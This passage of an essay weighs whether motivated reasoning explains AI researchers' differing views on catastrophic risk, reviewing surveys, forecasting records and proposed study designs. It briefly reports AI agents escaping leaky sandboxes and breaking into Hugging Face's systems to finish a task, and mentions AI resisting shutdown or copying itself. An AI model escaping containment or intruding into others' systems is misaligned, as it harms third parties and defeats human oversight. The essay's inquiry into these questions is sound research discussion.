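Arguments about motive also tend to provoke more arguments about motive. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander called the public writing of Steven Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the danger, "dishonorable". Alexander (2026) writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker denied making personal attacks and said he had mainly offered reasons why AI might not be so dangerous. Readers who want to know whether Pinker is right have to examine those reasons, regardless of how either man has behaved.

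The same applies to an event LeCun discussed with Forlini, the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents belonging to OpenAI. LeCun has "zero concerns" about this. He thinks the agents did what people had asked and escaped only because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". A worried researcher could answer that a system that breaks into another company's computers to complete a task is exactly what people should fear, and that engineers will make mistakes in future sandboxes too. Deciding between these views requires knowing what instructions the agents had and whether a well-built sandbox would have held more capable ones.

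## What surveys and forecasting records say about bias among researchers

Most AI researchers have never explained in public why they do or don't fear a catastrophe, but surveys have reached thousands of them. None measured motivated reasoning directly, though some collected answers that it should affect. Those answers can show, for example, whether researchers with more to lose worry less. Forecasting records also allow a comparison with people who have no career in AI.

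### How worried researchers are

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the best-known series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the predictions of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They answered in October 2023 and made up about 14 percent of those invited. Of these, 1,321 estimated how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent.

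Someone who answers 5 percent is hard to class as worried or unworried. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing, yet most of these researchers presumably continued their work. If they meant what they answered, they are more like Bengio, who says that in 2019 he agreed with an argument but did not act on it, than like someone who has convinced himself that the danger isn't real.

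The survey may overstate how worried researchers are. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited. He declined because many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to respond than others, but they could not check the opinions of people who did not answer.

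O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, also objected to asking for probabilities of extinction. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had published AI papers and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each drew about a tenth of the answers. 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. About 7.6 percent of those invited began the survey, and roughly 4 percent (4,260) gave usable responses.

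These results conflict less than they seem to. A researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still name misinformation as the main worry, because misinformation is already happening. So O'Donovan and colleagues show that few researchers put catastrophe first, but not that the others dismiss it.

More recent surveys have found more concern, but they don't establish a trend because each put different questions to different people. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if current practice continued, 18 of the risks had more than a 10 percent chance of a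 catastrophic outcome by 2030. But they counted a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, which is a much lower threshold than extinction.

Who takes part in a survey can affect its results more than anything else. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that answered nearly the same extinction question as the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. The audience's mean estimate was 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken.

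### Whether unworried researchers know the arguments

Bengio says that many machine-learning researchers have never looked at the papers on AI safety. If he is right, they may be unworried simply because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that tested this. About 1,090 people were invited, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 answered. Respondents rated how well they knew several ideas, including instrumental convergence, the subject of Bengio's 2019 debate with LeCun and Russell. 21 percent said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

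Respondents who knew AI safety concepts were only slightly more worried. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The gap was wider for scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people). Of those familiar with it, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

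Some of the link between knowing about the subject and worrying about it must arise because people who already worry have more reason to read about it. The sample also included a few safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

Field also tried to change people's minds. Each person read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. None had a clear effect. But only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each passage, and they read for less than five minutes. The experiment could therefore have detected only a large effect.

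In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates of Stanford interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose almost all of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The invitations did not mention AI safety, which should have kept worried researchers from being overrepresented, although few of those invited agreed to talk.

Gates interviewed AI researchers and presented the main arguments about losing control of AI. The researchers were split over whether the arguments were valid. Those who disagreed with the arguments often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of their work, would test systems before releasing them, or would not give a machine goals that led to trouble. Five to six months later, 51 percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led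 them to do something new at work.

The objections could be rationalisations, but an engineer with nothing at stake might also raise them after years of seeing faults found and fixed. The follow-up is more informative. Half of the researchers reported that an hour with a stranger had a lasting effect on them, which would be unlikely if they were working hard to avoid the thought. Many had probably never had to think the question through. However, the figure is self-reported, there was no comparison group, and "lasting effect" could mean only that they thought about the subject more often.

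Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain why people still disagree after discussing them for weeks. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk from AI. The concerned group were specialists and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events), put it at 0.12 percent.

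The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that finding out whether this had happened would close only about one point of the twenty-percentage-point gap between them. By the end of the project, neither group had moved far towards the other.

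The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the study's most thought-provoking findings. It makes it less likely that the sceptics were refusing to think about catastrophe, though a catastrophe centuries away is easier to contemplate. The sceptics mostly started by assuming that the world changes slowly, and wanted strong evidence before predicting otherwise.

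### Whether people with more at stake worry less

If researchers dismiss the danger to protect their interests, those with the most to protect should dismiss it most, which suggests comparing researchers at companies with those at universities. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 versus 3.27 on a five-point scale). But they agreed slightly less that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to worry about, and that people can always turn AI off. At most 18 respondents were from industry, so these differences are weak evidence.

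David Krueger, Bengio's former student, helped carry out a more detailed study. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 of the 182 researchers invited. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Those at the leading companies found it more plausible than the academics did that AI would then improve itself explosively.

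A simple theory of self-interest predicts the opposite, because company staff have the most reason to deny that their products could run out of control. But believing in that risk also makes their work important and their shares valuable. The academics are also a poor example of people defending a life's work, since five of the nine were doctoral students. Ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously.

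In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote of "a real risk" that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to help develop the means to slow it down. People with a large financial stake can evidently still see a danger and say so, but the stake may influence what they propose. The signatories asked for tools that would apply to every company, which would cost each company less than slowing down alone.

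All these comparisons concern money and employers, not the motive Bengio describes, which is the wish to feel good about one's work. Showing that company staff are no less worried than academics therefore does little to rule out that motive.

### Forecasts by people with no career in AI

Most of Bengio's colleagues also expected human-level AI to be far off, but they may have shared his motive for believing so. Superforecasters and members of the public are less likely to have that motive, since few of them have built their careers around AI.

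Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach 90 billion dollars by the end of 2026, but it had passed 100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

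Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued publicly that AI might match people by 2030, so Todd had reason to welcome the conclusion. But Todd also reports making the same mistake. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most other forecasters predicted a lower score, but the best score had reached 94 percent by September.

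Experts may no longer be more bullish about AI progress than superforecasters. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. People with no theory of their own to defend may change their minds faster, but a two-year gap on one question is weak evidence for that.

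Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the median predictions in one survey about 2025 were mostly close. Respondents expected AI to score 40 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of that year, and it scored 40.7 percent. They did underestimate progress on a test of hacking skills, where they expected 62 percent and AI reached 82 percent.

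Even so, people without a career in AI have also made Bengio's error of expecting advances in AI too late, and by Todd's figures their error was larger. Such a forecast can therefore be explained without motivated reasoning. Outsiders may have taken their dates partly from experts and so inherited any wishful bias in them, but that wouldn't explain why the outsiders' dates were later than the experts'.

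Researchers have also underestimated how soon AI would reach harmless achievements. Todd cites a December 2024 survey that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. A researcher who wanted to feel innocent of a future catastrophe had little reason to hope that AI would need another thirty years to solve such a problem. Most would probably have been delighted to be wrong. Their error looks like ordinary caution about a technology that was improving faster than anyone was used to.

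Todd's figures show that people can badly underestimate AI even after several surprises, which makes an honest mistake before the first surprise easier to believe. But the figures cover 2025 and 2026, when forecasters had seen ChatGPT and its successors, so they don't show what an outsider with Bengio's knowledge would have predicted in 2019.

Researchers can change their forecasts of AI progress without changing their estimates of catastrophic risk, since someone can expect very capable AI within five years and still think that engineers will keep it under control. Between the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, while their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome stayed at 5 percent. People who are unsure tend to pick round numbers, so the median may have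 hidden some real change. Still, most researchers evidently did not respond to ChatGPT as Bengio did.

The superforecasters in the 2023 collaboration are a more direct comparison because they estimated the danger itself. They had no AI careers to feel good about, yet they were far less worried than the specialists. The institute chose them for their scepticism, but its larger 2022 tournament had already found that generalist forecasters saw much less danger in AI than specialists did. So people can dismiss catastrophic risk, as well as predict a late date, without Bengio's motive.

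Superforecasters also have a stake in whether humanity survives. In the experiments with electric shocks, people were biased against seeing a threat to themselves, whatever they did for a living. Comparing AI researchers with other people can therefore reveal the effect of professional pride, but not the effect of a fear that everyone shares.

### Rival explanations of the disagreement

Researchers may disagree about AI for at least five reasons, each of which should leave a different pattern in the data.

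| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers have found so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity | People worry more once they learn the arguments | Those who know the arguments worry somewhat more. Short readings had no clear effect, but half of those interviewed at length reported a lasting one |
| Different expectations of progress | People worry more when they expect powerful AI sooner | Bengio did. The median researcher brought the date forward without raising the estimate of extinction |
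| Different standards of proof | Sceptics doubt all predictions of rapid change, pleasant ones included | Superforecasters doubted AI catastrophe, and also underestimated progress in mathematics and company revenue |
| Selection into jobs | Opinions differ between jobs, but people held them before they took the job | Safety researchers are much more worried than others. These surveys did not follow anyone from one job to another |
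| Motive | People with more to lose worry less, and judge unwelcome evidence more strictly than welcome evidence | Worry does not clearly fall as financial stakes rise. These surveys did not test how strictly researchers judge evidence |

Different standards of proof seem to explain the widest gap, which is between the concerned specialists and the superforecasters. One of Field's respondents applied a strict standard and rejected a passage that extrapolated current trends, writing that by the same logic transistors would eventually be smaller than physics allows. A motivated reasoner could raise the same objection, but would tend to drop it when a trend led to a welcome outcome. The superforecasters who underestimated the companies' revenue seem to have been cautious in general.

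Among ordinary researchers, unfamiliarity with the arguments probably matters more than motivated reasoning. Most of those Field surveyed did not know one of the basic arguments for the danger, and many of those Gates interviewed kept thinking about the danger afterwards. Both findings fit poorly with the idea that unworried researchers have mostly recognized the danger and avoided thinking about it.

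The explanations can also combine. A researcher who dreads concluding that AI could be catastrophic may avoid papers on the risk, and then look merely uninformed in a survey. The same dread could lead a researcher to set a higher standard of proof or choose a job where nobody raises the subject. Comparing only researchers with equal knowledge would exclude any effect dread had on what they read. Motive could therefore matter more than the table suggests, but no survey has shown that it does.

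### A study that could isolate motive

Surveying the same researchers as they change jobs could show whether working at an AI company lowers their estimates of the risk. Suppose that the people a company hires and those it narrowly rejects both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent on average when they apply. A year later, those it hired say 6 percent and those it rejected say 9 percent. The job would then have lowered their estimate by about 3 points. Selection could not explain the difference, because both groups began with the same average estimate and wanted the same job.

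A new job also brings new colleagues and private information, either of which could legitimately change someone's mind. A study could test for bias more directly by following researchers whose funding changes but whose workplace does not. Some funders choose by lottery among applications of similar quality, so the study could compare winners and losers who stay in the same laboratories. If researchers who won money to build more capable systems became less worried than those who lost, and researchers who won money for safety work became more worried, both groups would have reason to doubt their own judgment of the risk.

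Much of what is needed to study this bias over time already exists. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes a 2019 survey that recontacted people who had answered in 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that follows AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for three years. To study bias, the panel would need to ask its experts about their employers, grants and shares, and to recruit enough experts that some change jobs each year.

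An experiment could test the motive Bengio describes, which none of this would do because a new employer or grant doesn't change what a researcher has already built. In the dissonance studies Kunda reviewed, people stopped adjusting their attitudes when they had another way to feel good about themselves. Half of a group of AI researchers could therefore begin by writing about something they are proud of that is unrelated to AI, while the other half wrote about their journey to work. All of them would then judge the same methods from a short study of whether AI systems resist being shut down, but half of each writing group would read that the systems resisted and the other half that they did not.

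Unworried researchers would probably find more fault with the alarming version, but that alone would prove little, since people reasonably question results that surprise them. If writing about something else they are proud of made them less harsh, part of their criticism must have come from the wish to think well of themselves, because the writing would tell them nothing about AI. Worried researchers should take the same test, to see whether they become kinder to the reassuring version. With four groups on each side, the experiment would need several hundred people, many more than the 87 who finished Field's reading task.
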